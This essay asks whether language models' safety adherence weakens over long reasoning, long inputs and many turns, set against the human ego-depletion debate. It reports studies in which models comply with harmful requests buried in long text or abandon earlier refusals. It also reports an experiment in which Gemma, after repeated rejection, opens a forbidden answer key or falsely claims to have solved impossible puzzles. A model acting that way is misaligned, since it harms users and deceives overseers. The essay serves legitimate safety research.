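# Does Safety Adherence Run Out? Long Reasoning, Long Context and the Lessons of Ego Depletion

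## The question, and how a language model reads a long text

Large language models are computer programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on them. Developers train these models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and businesses that build on them often add their own safety rules. Safety adherence is how reliably a model refuses harmful requests and follows the safety rules it learned in training or received from its operator. That reliability can change after a model has read or written a lot of other text, and there is more than one explanation.

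In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash 100 harmful requests, each word for word. The model fulfilled none of them when they appeared alone. The researchers then put the same requests at random points in text from books. The model stayed safe in 72% of cases with roughly 12,000 words of book text, and in 55% with roughly 48,000 words, the length of a short novel.

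An automated judge scored each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5, full compliance, counted as unsafe, so the 55% includes vague and half-finished replies as well as refusals. Gemini 3 Flash also did worst of the fifteen models. The average fell only from 100% to 95%, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%. Safety fell further in older models. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave sixteen models risky instructions with and without a related document of about 5,400 words, and all sixteen were less safe with the document. GPT-4o fell from 73.7% to 40.4%. For the second figure, a case counted as safe only if the model answered safely both when the instruction came before the document and when it came after.

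One answer is that restraint draws on a limited store and too little is left after heavy use, as the theory of ego depletion claimed about human willpower. The other is that the content and position of the added text have changed how the whole text affects what the model writes next, and nothing has run out.

### Tokens, context and fixed weights

Models process text in tokens. These range from one character to a whole word, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* In English, 100 tokens make about 75 words. The context is all the text that a model reads when it produces the next token. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory", separate from the far larger body of text the model was trained on. The context holds the user's messages, any documents, the results of software tools and the model's own earlier replies. It also holds the system prompt,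 a set of standing instructions that the user usually can't see. These can cover tone and role, and UVA RC's *Terminology*, a University of Virginia glossary, also lists safety constraints. Contexts can now be very long. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a limit of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 2,500 pages if 200,000 tokens fill about 500.

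To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the context, and repeats the process. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. OpenAI, for one, does not show this text as part of the answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that when a model uses a chain of thought, whether it refuses can be determined before the reasoning starts, at any point during it, or at the transition from reasoning to reply. Without one, refusal depends entirely on the boundary between the user's prompt and the first word of the reply.

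The text a model reads can differ from what the user sees on the screen. According to Anthropic, newer Claude models keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the context by default, while most older ones drop it. When a conversation nears the context limit, compaction can replace its earlier parts with a summary so that the work can continue. If a safety rule was in the replaced part and the summary leaves it out, the model can no longer read that rule.

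Models learn to refuse through training. According to Anthropic, a model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and developers then refine it with further examples and human feedback. Refusal training is the part of that refinement that rewards a model for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B was trained with a version called deliberative alignment. According to Yamaguchi and colleagues, the model learned to recall written safety policies and reason over them in its chain of thought, and a second model then judged its answers and supplied the reward. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes training GPT-5 to give a partial or general answer, rather than refuse, where the full answer would be unsafe, so a falling refusal rate can overstate a loss of safety.

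All this training works by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a context into a next token. The weights stay fixed while the model answers, even if it refuses a hundred requests or reasons for an hour. Two copies of a model with the same context will compute the same probabilities for the next token (apart from tiny numerical differences between computers), whatever either copy did beforehand.

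Experimenters rely on this. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) asked models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then made the request in a fresh context "with no memory" of the prediction. Products that link conversations have to pass information between them. For example, the "safety summaries" in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) are short notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in a later chat. So if some store runs down during a conversation, it must be in the context or in what the model computes from the context.

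### How a model draws on its context

At each token, the model builds an internal state, a long list of numbers that it revises through a series of layers. Attention lets the state at one token take in information from others. The model assigns a share to every token up to and including the current one, mixes their information in those proportions, and adds the result to the current token's internal state. A formula called softmax ensures that the shares are never negative and always sum to one. Engineers call these shares attention weights, which is confusing because the model computes them anew for every token, while its own weights stay fixed.

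Since the shares sum to one, text that gains attention takes it from other text. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) used this property to study guardrails, models that label text as safe or unsafe. It measured how attention from the token at which a guardrail gives its verdict was divided among the harmful passage, the harmless text around it and everything else, such as the system prompt. This division shows where attention goes, but it does not by itself show that behaviour will change, because a small share may still carry enough information.

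Each layer contains many attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own shares of attention. Heads specialise to some degree, so an average over all of them can hide what a few are doing. In the six guardrails that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, the top 5% of heads accounted for 28% to 52% of the attention to the harmful passage.

To find out what an internal state contains, researchers often train a linear probe. This is a simple statistical model that multiplies each number in the state by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, built one to predict refusal. If h is the internal state at one token, w the list of coefficients and b a constant, then

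P(refusal) = σ(w · h + b),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. They call this probability the refusal score. Their probe learned from 256 examples and was right more than 95% of the time on examples outside its training set. Because it needs only one internal state, the researchers could follow the score along the chain of thought and watch a refusal become more or less likely before the model had written a word of its answer.

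A high score in the middle of the reasoning may mean that the model is on course to refuse, or only that its internal state reflects harmful subject matter. The examples of refusal came from a collection of harmful requests and the examples of ordinary answers came from everyday chat, so a probe that had only learned to detect harmful subject matter would have passed the same test.

### Recognising harm and complying anyway

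A model can write a harmful answer because nothing in its internal state marks the request as harmful, or despite that mark being present. Guardrails show the first kind of failure in isolation, since they only label text and don't answer requests. Chen and colleagues found that guardrails miss more harmful passages as the surrounding harmless text grows. The reasoning models with weak safety training in Yin and colleagues' study look more like the second case. Their refusal scores rose during the chain of thought, held at about the level of better-trained models, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer.

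Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for this division inside the models. Internal states at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful. At the end of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later, the states clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. The researchers used these clusters to extract two directions, which are patterns of numbers that can be added to an internal state. Adding one pushes the state towards "harmful", and adding the other pushes it towards "refuse". Either push can make a model refuse a harmless instruction.

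*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a post about the work, describes a further test to tell the directions apart. The researchers gave models a harmless instruction and asked whether it could cause harm. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". The first result is more persuasive, because a model that had simply become readier to refuse would probably also answer "No". *HARC* (2026) found a similar separation in five model families, although how far the two directions diverge depends on the layer.

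The balance between these failures can shift within a single model. Fu and colleagues classified GPT-OSS-20B's replies to a harder kind of request, in which the model had to infer the harmful aim from a long text. At the lowest reasoning effort, the model failed to identify the harm in 72.7% of cases and gave a warning but complied in 20.3%. At the highest, those figures fell to 13.0% and 10.0%, so most of the improvement was in recognition. Lost attention to the harmful passage would explain failed recognition well, but it is a weaker explanation for why a model gives a warning and then complies.

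### Three kinds of length

"Long" has three meanings in this research. Reasoning length is the number of tokens in the chain of thought, input length is the number of tokens in the text given to the model, and turn count is the number of exchanges in a conversation. All three make the context longer, but they add different material. A long input may be mostly text unrelated to the request, such as a novel placed around it. A long chain of thought adds the model's own work on the request. Extra turns add new user messages, which may include persuasion, and the model's earlier refusals or concessions.

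Longer reasoning and longer input can have opposite effects on safety in the same model. Fu and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on requests whose aim had to be inferred. At low reasoning effort, the model stayed safe in 72% of cases with no added text, but in only 12% with 64,000 tokens of added text. High reasoning effort raised the latter figure to 63%, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning generally weakens refusal. However, Yin and colleagues found that two poorly aligned models refused more often when their chain of thought was cut short, so the effect of reasoning length varies.

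Longer input can make a model refuse more often or less often. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) placed up to 200,000 random tokens after a harmful task. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell by at least half from about 80%.

The best-known report on turn count comes from OpenAI, which acknowledged in 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages. The company wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the exchange grows. The model's weights do not change during a conversation, so the training itself cannot degrade, but its influence on the next reply can weaken. In May 2026 OpenAI reported on updates that included training ChatGPT to make better use of warning signs from earlier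 in a conversation. Safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, which suggests that part of the problem was how the model used its context.

Models differ widely here too. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), measured how often an initial refusal later gave way to unsafe compliance. The share was 10% or less for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6, 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. The agents faced continued pressure, so the figures cannot separate the effect of more turns from the effect of more pressure.

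## Ego depletion in people: the theory, the evidence and the failed replications

Ego depletion is the hypothesis that using self-control on one task leaves a person with less of it for the next. The social psychologist Roy Baumeister and three colleagues coined the term in 1998 in homage to Freud, who thought of the self as partly composed of energy (Baumeister and Vohs, 2016). Psychologists have since run more than 1,000 studies of ego depletion. Large replications in 2016 and 2021 found an effect close to zero, but one in 2025 that used much longer tasks found a moderate effect.

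### The radish experiment and the strength model

In the best known of the 1998 experiments, 67 students who had skipped a meal came to a laboratory that smelled of freshly baked chocolate-chip cookies. Some sat in front of the cookies but could eat only radishes, others could eat the chocolate, and a third group saw no food. All then tried to trace geometric figures without lifting the pencil or going over a line twice. The figures had no solution, so the time before a student gave up measured persistence rather than skill. The radish group gave up after about 8 minutes on average, compared with about 19 for the chocolate group and 21 for the group that saw no food.

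Baumeister proposed that resisting the chocolate had used up something the students needed to resist the urge to quit. Other early experiments had the same structure. People who amplified or stifled their emotions during a film afterwards squeezed a handgrip for less time than people who only watched it. People who suppressed a forbidden thought were then worse at holding back laughter.

This two-task design became standard. One group does a task that requires self-control, while a control group does a similar task that requires little. Both groups then do an unrelated second task that requires self-control. If the first task uses up a resource that both tasks need, the first group should do worse on the second task. *The Strength Model of Self-Control* (Baumeister, Vohs and Tice, 2007) contrasted this with the possibility that self-control works like a mental program that the first task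 switches on, in which case the first group should do better.

A weakness of this design, raised in *Is Ego Depletion Real?* (Friese, Loschelder and colleagues, 2019), is that the first task may differ from the control task in more than the self-control it requires. For example, eating radishes next to a plate of cookies is also annoying, and an annoyed student may have less patience with an impossible puzzle.

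Baumeister and colleagues compared self-control to a muscle, which tires with use, and called their theory the strength model. Its boldest claim is that very different kinds of self-control draw on a single resource, so managing one's emotions can weaken one's physical grip, and a tense conversation can impair performance on a test of attention. They also reported that people who practised self-control in one area, such as spending, improved in unrelated areas, such as studying, much as exercise strengthens a muscle.

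### Glucose, and the move from exhaustion to conservation

For a time, glucose was a candidate for the physical resource behind self-control. In 2007 Matthew Gailliot, Baumeister and others reported that acts of self-control lowered blood glucose, and that lower levels predicted worse self-control afterwards. Drinking lemonade helped to counteract the effect when it contained sugar, but not when it contained a diet sweetener.

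This account has not held up well. Later experiments did not consistently reproduce the drop in blood glucose, as Baumeister's own group has acknowledged. *The bitter truth about sugar and willpower* examined the glucose experiments with p-curve analysis, which looks at the p-values of the significant results in a literature. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it falls below 0.05. Studies of a real effect tend to produce many p-values far below that threshold, unlike selective reporting of chance findings. The glucose studies provided only weak evidence by this standard, and the analysis also found signs that publication or reporting bias had affected the effect sizes.

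The strength model changed early on. It first held that people performed badly on the second task because too little of the resource remained. But depleted people did well on the second task if the experimenters offered them money, which is hard to explain if the resource has gone. Baumeister and colleagues therefore proposed that people start conserving the resource long before it runs out, as tired athletes do. In support, they cited experiments in which people held back more on the second task when they expected a third. People who did exert themselves on the second task did especially badly on an unexpected third. By 2016 Baumeister and Vohs thought that the brain probably monitors its energy use and cuts back when the rate is unsustainable.

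Conservation makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, because the theory can then explain both bad and good performance by depleted people, either as saving the resource or as having a good enough reason to spend it. The prediction about the third task is more useful. A resource that has been drawn down twice should leave a larger deficit, whereas if money only restores a person's interest, there is no obvious reason for performance to drop further afterwards.

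### The published evidence and its missing studies

By 2010 there were enough experiments for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate. *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (Hagger, Wood and colleagues, 2010) covered 83 studies containing 198 separate tests. The average effect was d = 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values compatible with the data) from 0.57 to 0.67.

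The statistic d, known as Cohen's d, expresses the difference between two groups relative to how much people vary within each group:

d = (average of the control group − average of the depleted group) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures the typical distance of a person's score from the average. If scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.62 means that a randomly chosen person from the control group would outperform a randomly chosen depleted person about 67% of the time. At d = 0 the figure would be 50%. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

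Evan Carter and Michael McCullough had believed in ego depletion but could not produce it in their own laboratory, so they turned to this meta-analysis to learn which tasks and sample sizes would work. In *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, Carter and McCullough (2014) argued that the meta-analysis's average effect was badly inflated. Journals prefer significant results, so a meta-analysis of published studies can find a substantial effect even when the true effect is zero.

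The 2010 meta-analysis included a "fail-safe" calculation meant to rule this out. It estimated that 50,445 unpublished experiments with an average effect of zero would have to exist before the overall effect disappeared. Carter and McCullough objected that the method rests on unrealistic assumptions. If the true effect is zero and journals print mainly positive results, the unpublished studies will have an average effect below zero, and far fewer of them would be needed to cancel out the published ones.

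Their own argument relied on the relationship between the size of a study and its result. Small studies have large standard errors, which means that chance moves their estimates around a lot. If every study reached print, the small ones would scatter evenly on both sides of the true effect. If only significant results do, the small studies in print will be those that chance pushed far upwards, because a small study needs a large effect to reach significance. Reported effects will then grow as studies get smaller. One of the corrections that Carter and McCullough used, the precision-effect test, fits a line to this pattern:

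dᵢ = b₀ + b₁ · SEᵢ + error,

where dᵢ is the effect reported by study i and SEᵢ is its standard error. More precise studies count for more in the fit. The slope b₁ shows how strongly the reported effect depends on imprecision, and b₀ estimates what a perfectly precise study, with a standard error of zero, would find.

For ego depletion, the slope was steep and b₀ was not distinguishable from zero. *Cognitive Reserve?* (2024) notes in a review of the dispute that this corrected estimate was slightly negative. The test tends to overcorrect when there is a real effect, a known flaw that Carter and McCullough describe. Small studies can also report larger effects for innocent reasons, such as using more intensive procedures. The analysis was therefore a good reason to distrust 0.62, but it could not establish that the true figure was zero.

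Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis, who co-wrote the 2010 meta-analysis, reproduced the new calculations but did not accept the conclusion. Their reply, *It is premature to regard the ego-depletion effect as "Too Incredible"* (Hagger and Chatzisarantis, 2014), appeared the same year. They then organised a test that did not depend on the published literature.

### The replications of 2016 and 2021

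For *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues (2016) ran the same experiment in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. They preregistered the study, recording its methods and analyses in advance so that they could not adjust them to suit the results. The laboratories would also report whatever they found, so no studies would be missing.

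The experiment came from a 2014 study by Chandra Sripada and colleagues, who had found an effect of d = 0.69. Participants saw words on a screen. The control group pressed a key whenever a word contained the letter "e", while the depletion group had to hold back if another vowel was close to the "e". Both groups then took an attention test that required ignoring misleading digits. The combined effect was d = 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

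*The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?*, a contemporary account by the pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic, reports that the organisers had asked the laboratories for predictions and that 22 of the 23 expected at least a small effect. Two laboratories found a significant effect in the expected direction, and one found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Among English-speaking participants, the estimate rose to 0.14 but was still not significant.

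Baumeister and Vohs objected to the choice of task and promised a replication of their own. Vohs led it with Brandon Schmeichel, who had also published on depletion. The study, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), involved 36 laboratories and 3,531 participants. Specialists in ego depletion proposed the tasks, and the participating laboratories rated how well each would work. Analysts from outside the field did the first analysis blind, using data in which a colleague had swapped the labels on the main outcome columns.

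In twenty laboratories, participants first spent seven minutes crossing out every "e" on a page of printed text, which built a habit. On a second page, for eight minutes, the control group kept crossing out every "e", while the depletion group had to leave some of them, depending on the vowels around them. Everyone then tried to trace figures, as in the radish experiment, and two thirds of the figures were impossible to trace. The other sixteen laboratories asked participants to write about a recent trip for five minutes, and the depletion group could not use any word containing an "a" or an "n". Everyone then answered estimation questions, such as how many seeds there are in a watermelon.

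The preregistered result was d = 0.06, with a confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.14. At that size, a person from the control group would outperform a depleted person about 52% of the time. Vohs and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. They compared an effect of exactly zero with a positive effect centred on 0.30, a value roughly midway between the estimates of 2010 and 2016. The data were 4.4 times more likely if the effect was zero. This counts as moderate evidence against an effect of about 0.30, but it is much weaker evidence against an effect of 0.05.

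The manipulation checks, which measure whether a treatment changed what it was meant to change, make this more informative than an ordinary null result. People in the depletion group rated the first task as far more effortful (d = 1.64) and frustrating (d = 1.14) than the control group did, but reported only slightly more fatigue (d = 0.24). The difference in effort was also much larger for the writing task (3.09) than for the letter task (0.46), yet the effect on later performance was 0.01 after the writing task and 0.12 after the letter task. If effort drains a resource, the writing task should have had the larger effect. However, the two versions also used different second tasks, and one may have been more sensitive than the other.

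The depletion group did give up on the impossible figures sooner, by about 27 seconds out of roughly 17 minutes, and this difference was significant on its own. The planned measure, which combined this time with the number of attempts, was not significant. The gap between the radish and chocolate groups in 1998 was over ten minutes, though the later experimenters stopped everyone at 20 minutes, which may have hidden part of the difference.

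There is also a legitimate dispute over which participants to include. The preregistered rules excluded 1,068 people, 30% of the sample, for reasons such as using a phone or making too many errors on the letter task. Some rules could remove more people from one group than from the other. For example, one rule excluded 83 people for using forbidden letters in their stories, and only the depletion group had forbidden letters. When Vohs and colleagues included everyone, in an exploratory analysis they had not planned in advance, the effect was d = 0.08 and statistically significant, but the Bayesian version was inconclusive. In practical terms, 0.06 and 0.08 are almost the same, and both are about a tenth of the 2010 estimate.

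The 2021 data also show how publication bias could have produced the older literature. Estimates from the 36 laboratories ranged from −0.29 to 0.83, and only one laboratory found an effect that was significant on its own (d = 0.54). If each had run its experiment alone and only the significant result had been published, readers would have seen a single study with an effect close to the one the 2010 meta-analysis reported.

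### Baumeister's defence

Baumeister has not accepted that these studies refute the theory. He had suggested several established procedures for the 2016 replication, but the organisers wanted tasks that a computer could administer and that did not depend on language or culture. He then passed along the Sripada task, which met those conditions but had been used by few researchers. Hagger and Chatzisarantis wrote that they chose it on Baumeister's recommendation. Neuroskeptic quotes Baumeister and Vohs as replying that they had meant "Sure, go ahead", not that the task was a definitive test.

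Sripada's group had its own explanation, which was that its participants were probably more committed to the study than the unpaid students in most of the 23 laboratories. They had come to a psychiatric clinic for a drug trial, received $20 and waited an hour for a capsule of Ritalin or placebo to take effect. This may be so, but an effect that depends on such conditions would be much narrower than the strength model, which is supposed to cover dieting, spending and everyday conversation.

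Baumeister's fullest statement is *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, an undated guest post on the blog Unsafe Science, which he wrote in response to a replication published in October 2025. He contends that ego depletion may be the best-replicated finding in social psychology, with hundreds of significant results from laboratories on several continents. He attributes most failures to researchers who never depleted their participants and so never tested the theory. He cites a reanalysis of the 2016 data by the psychologist Junhua Dang, in which the few signs of real depletion were associated with worse performance, as the theory predicts.

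Similarly, in the 2021 study, self-reported fatigue was the only variable that made a significant difference to the size of the effect. Among people who said the first task had tired them more, the depletion group did worse. However, the experimenters assigned tasks at random, not levels of fatigue. Someone who reports exhaustion after eight minutes of crossing out letters may be ill, short of sleep or uninterested, and might have done badly on the second task anyway. People also reported their fatigue after finishing the second task, so doing badly on it could have affected their answers.

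Baumeister denies that the published findings are chance results. If they were, he argues, as many studies should find the opposite, with people performing better when depleted, and almost none do. This would be a strong argument if journals published every result. But a researcher who expects depletion and finds the reverse may well conclude that the experiment went wrong and leave the result unpublished. Carter and McCullough describe this kind of one-sided selection.

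He also complains that an editor made one multi-laboratory team feature the failed analysis and bury the successful one in a supplementary file. He does not name the study, but the description fits the 2021 replication. If he means that one, "bury" is too strong. The details are in the supplement, but the abstract reports the significant result from the full sample, and the team had committed in advance to the analysis it featured.

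### Longer tasks and ordinary fatigue

The replication that prompted Baumeister's post is the best recent evidence for an effect. In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) proposed that earlier replications had failed because their first tasks were too mild. They had participants spend 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding first task, repeatedly looking away from a target that appeared suddenly on the screen. In the second task, participants had to respond to some signals and withhold a response to others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 participants, the effect was between d = 0.31 and 0.35, with almost no variation between samples. The data were more than 700 times more likely if there was an effect than if there was none.

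Some of the samples took part online, which weakens one of Baumeister's explanations for the failed 2016 replication, that computer-administered procedures don't work. The length of the first task looks like a better explanation. It ranged from five to fifteen minutes in the 2021 study, and the 2010 meta-analysis had already found that it affected the result.

Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who took part in both failed replications, accepts the new result but doesn't think it vindicates ego depletion. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, Inzlicht points out that researchers have studied mental fatigue for over a century and have usually found that it takes hours of effort to appear, not minutes. The theory of ego depletion proposed a special resource that a few minutes of resisting cookies could drain. On this view, the new study shows that tired people perform worse, but it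 doesn't support the hundreds of older experiments that used short tasks. Inzlicht thinks researchers should test each of those findings again from scratch, and estimates that an experiment with the longer task would need about 320 participants.

Inzlicht's reading seems to me too modest a claim to dispute, but the two tasks support it further.

Both tasks require people to suppress an automatic response, so a decline in performance from one to the other could come from fatigue in that particular skill. Such a decline does not show that a single resource serves unrelated kinds of self-control.

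Prolonged effort does seem to change the brain. In *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity*, Ordali, Marcos-Prieto and colleagues (2024) found that long, demanding tasks produced sleep-like activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and restraint, while people were awake. In that state, people behaved more aggressively in economic games and were more willing to punish others out of spite. This is a possible physical basis for the everyday experience of self-control weakening after long effort, though it looks more like tiredness than like a resource running out.

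The evidence remains mixed. *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* (2025) lists preregistered experiments that found an effect and others that did not, and most of the effects found were smaller than expected. The evidence best fits the view that a few minutes of self-control have little or no effect afterwards, while half an hour or more of hard mental work has a moderate one.

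### Explanations without a resource

Even a reliable decline in self-control would not show that anything had run out, because people's priorities could have shifted instead. Inzlicht and Schmeichel proposed in 2012 that after people spend time doing what they ought to do, they become keener to do what they enjoy, and they pay less attention to signs that they need to control themselves and more to possible rewards. This account fits the 2025 paper on rewards, whose participants responded more strongly to rewards after exercising self-control.

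Baumeister and colleagues had argued against a simpler version of this idea, that people feel they have done enough on the first task and refuse to try on the second. They cited evidence that depleted people put up with more boredom than others on a second task. Vohs and colleagues tested the motivational account by asking participants how motivated they had been on the second task. The groups gave almost identical answers, and the data favoured no difference by about 34 to 1. But the groups also performed almost identically, so there was hardly any decline in performance that a loss of motivation could explain.

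In 2013, Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed an explanation based on opportunity cost. The mental processes used for demanding tasks can do only a few things at once, so using them on one task means giving up the benefits of using them on another. In this account, the feeling of effort signals that the alternatives have become more attractive than the current task. People slacken because they have something better to do with their mental capacity, which remains intact. The decline should therefore depend on what else is available. A person with a phone within reach should give up sooner than a person in an empty room, even if both have exerted themselves equally.

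A third proposal is that depletion depends on what people believe about willpower. Veronika Job, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton reported in 2010 that depletion appeared mainly in people who thought of willpower as limited. Vohs, Baumeister and Schmeichel later reproduced this for mild depletion, but found that believing willpower is unlimited no longer protected people after more severe exertion. Beliefs about willpower made no significant difference in the 2021 replication, but that experiment found almost no depletion, so it was a weak test of what moderates the effect.

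Under both these explanations and the conservation version of the strength model, a tired person can still perform well for a good enough reward. But if people have drawn on a reserve, as the strength model holds, they should perform worse after a burst of effort and recover with rest. If their priorities have changed instead, a new incentive or a more interesting task should be enough to restore their performance, without rest or a later decline. Most two-task experiments end too early to distinguish these possibilities.

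### The parole judges

Baumeister also cites evidence from outside the laboratory. Doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics late in a shift, and hospital workers wash their hands less often as the day goes on. Inzlicht accepts these findings but sees them as examples of fatigue after hours of work. The most famous field study is of judges.

In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso published an analysis of 1,112 parole rulings by eight experienced judges in Israel. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. At the start of a session, the judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time. The rate fell during the session, almost to zero by the end of some, and returned to about 65% after the break. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions had worn the judges down, so they increasingly chose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where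 he was. Food and rest appeared to restore them.

The decline and recovery would be strong evidence for a resource if the cases late in a session were similar to those at the start, but the order of cases wasn't random. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard examined how the hearings worked and found that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Within each group, prisoners without a lawyer usually came last, and they were much less likely to win parole. A run of weaker cases before each break would produce a fall and a recovery even if the judges never tired.

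Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they took legal representation into account. That answers part of the objection, but cases can differ in ways the records don't capture. In 2016, Andreas Glöckner suggested that scheduling might also contribute to the decline. Favourable rulings took longer than refusals, so a judge who avoids starting a long case just before a break will hear mostly short ones, and therefore mostly refusals, at the end of the session. In simulations, such scheduling produced part of the decline without any fatigue or hunger.

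The order of cases could have been random only if someone had randomized it, and the same is true of the order in which a language model receives requests during a conversation.

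## What "used up" would mean for a language model, and what each explanation predicts

The strength model was a theory about people, but it translates into five claims about a language model:

1. The model needs some limited quantity in order to refuse.
2. Refusing spends it.
3. Neutral work of the same length spends less.
4. The loss carries over, so refusing one kind of request weakens refusal of other kinds.
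5. A break restores it.

The claim about neutral work matters most. If a harmless recipe weakened later refusals as much as an actual refusal did, length would explain the decline and there would be no reason to talk about restraint. The five claims fit into one line of bookkeeping:

rₖ₊₁ = rₖ − cₖ + gₖ,

where rₖ is the amount left before exchange k, cₖ is what that exchange costs, and gₖ is what the model regains before the next one. According to the resource account, c is larger for a refusal than for a neutral exchange of equal length, g is positive during a break, and the model becomes less likely to refuse as r falls.

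### Where a store could be

Most current language models are transformers, a design built around attention. A transformer computes its probabilities for the next token from two things only:

P(next token) = f(θ, x₁, …, xₜ),

where θ stands for the weights and x₁ to xₜ are the tokens in the context. The weights stay fixed, so r can exist only as something the model computes from the text. The software does keep intermediate results for earlier tokens to save time, but it could throw them away and compute them again from the same text.

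This has odd consequences for the resource account. A fresh copy of the model that has never refused anything would become fully depleted as soon as someone pasted in a record of another copy's refusals, and deleting the record would restore it at once. Reading about another student's struggle with the radishes does not use up a person's own willpower. If a product drops the chain of thought from earlier turns, the effort in that reasoning can affect later turns only through the answers it produced.

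Engineers already depend on this property. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps a log of everything that happens, stored outside the agent. If the program that calls Claude crashes, a new one reads the log and resumes from the last event.

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to pasting in another copy's record. The researchers gave Google's Gemma 3 27B impossible puzzles and rejected every answer. Over eight turns, the model's average expressed frustration rose from 1.5 to 5.5 on a 0–10 scale. They then trained a calmer version, which cut the share of highly frustrated replies from 35% to 0.3%. But when this version had to continue paraphrased text from some of the original model's worst breakdowns, 38% of its continuations were highly frustrated. The calmer version had not produced those breakdowns,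 so the text alone was enough to carry the frustration over.

A transformer has limited resources, but none of them is used up in the way the resource account requires. Attention is limited, but the model divides it afresh at every token, so attention used for one token doesn't reduce what is available for the next. Computing a token takes the same sequence of layers whether it belongs to a refusal or any other answer. The context does fill up, but every token takes the same amount of space, and a refusal often uses fewer tokens than the answer it replaces.

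If a user leaves a conversation overnight and then returns to it, the model computes from the same tokens as before, unless the software adds the time or the user mentions the break.

### Functional depletion

A better version of the resource account is functional depletion, in which a long record of restraint might lead a model to behave as a tired person would, although nothing has run out. This could happen because the context records what the model has done, and human writing is full of people who hold out, tire and give in. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) makes the general idea plausible by arguing that training pushes models to act like characters with human traits, and that they may develop internal machinery that emulates parts of human psychology.

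*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, a model had to write "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eight models gave in during about a sixth of 84,540 runs, and the researchers classified the reasons the models gave. Fatigue or depletion accounted for 10.6% of the reasons overall and 19.7% in the last six steps.

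Bogdanov and colleagues think the models most likely reproduced the way people write about self-control. The task also told the models which step they had reached, so tiredness was a natural reason to give in later steps. The reasons also changed with the assigned role. Models playing a child mostly cited desire, while models playing an older person mostly weighed costs and benefits.

The models' behavior is better evidence than their written output. If waiting drains something, the risk of giving in should rise from step to step. In the combined data, 6.2% of runs ended at the first step and the risk was low afterwards. That pattern could be misleading, because the models and roles most prone to giving in drop out early, leaving those less prone to it. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had a second wave of failures late in the task, and their outputs cited fatigue more often. They are the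 study's best candidates for functional depletion, but it had no comparison in which a model went through 20 steps with nothing to resist.

Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, did include a neutral comparison. They gave Gemma 3 27B either seven rejections of its answers or seven neutral replies, then a chance to misbehave. Depending on the scenario, the model could open a forbidden answer key, claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, agree with a false statement or quit. It misbehaved in 49% of cases after neutral replies and 65% after rejections. Length can't explain this difference, since both groups had the same number of turns.

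The details fit the resource account less well. Almost all of the increase came from opening the answer key, which rose by 38 percentage points. A general loss of restraint should have increased the other kinds of misbehaviour too. A model that has failed seven times also has a new reason to look up the answer, and in one reply the model explained that it had "exhausted all logical approaches". Rejection did not make the model worse at correcting arithmetic errors, so its general ability seems to have been intact.

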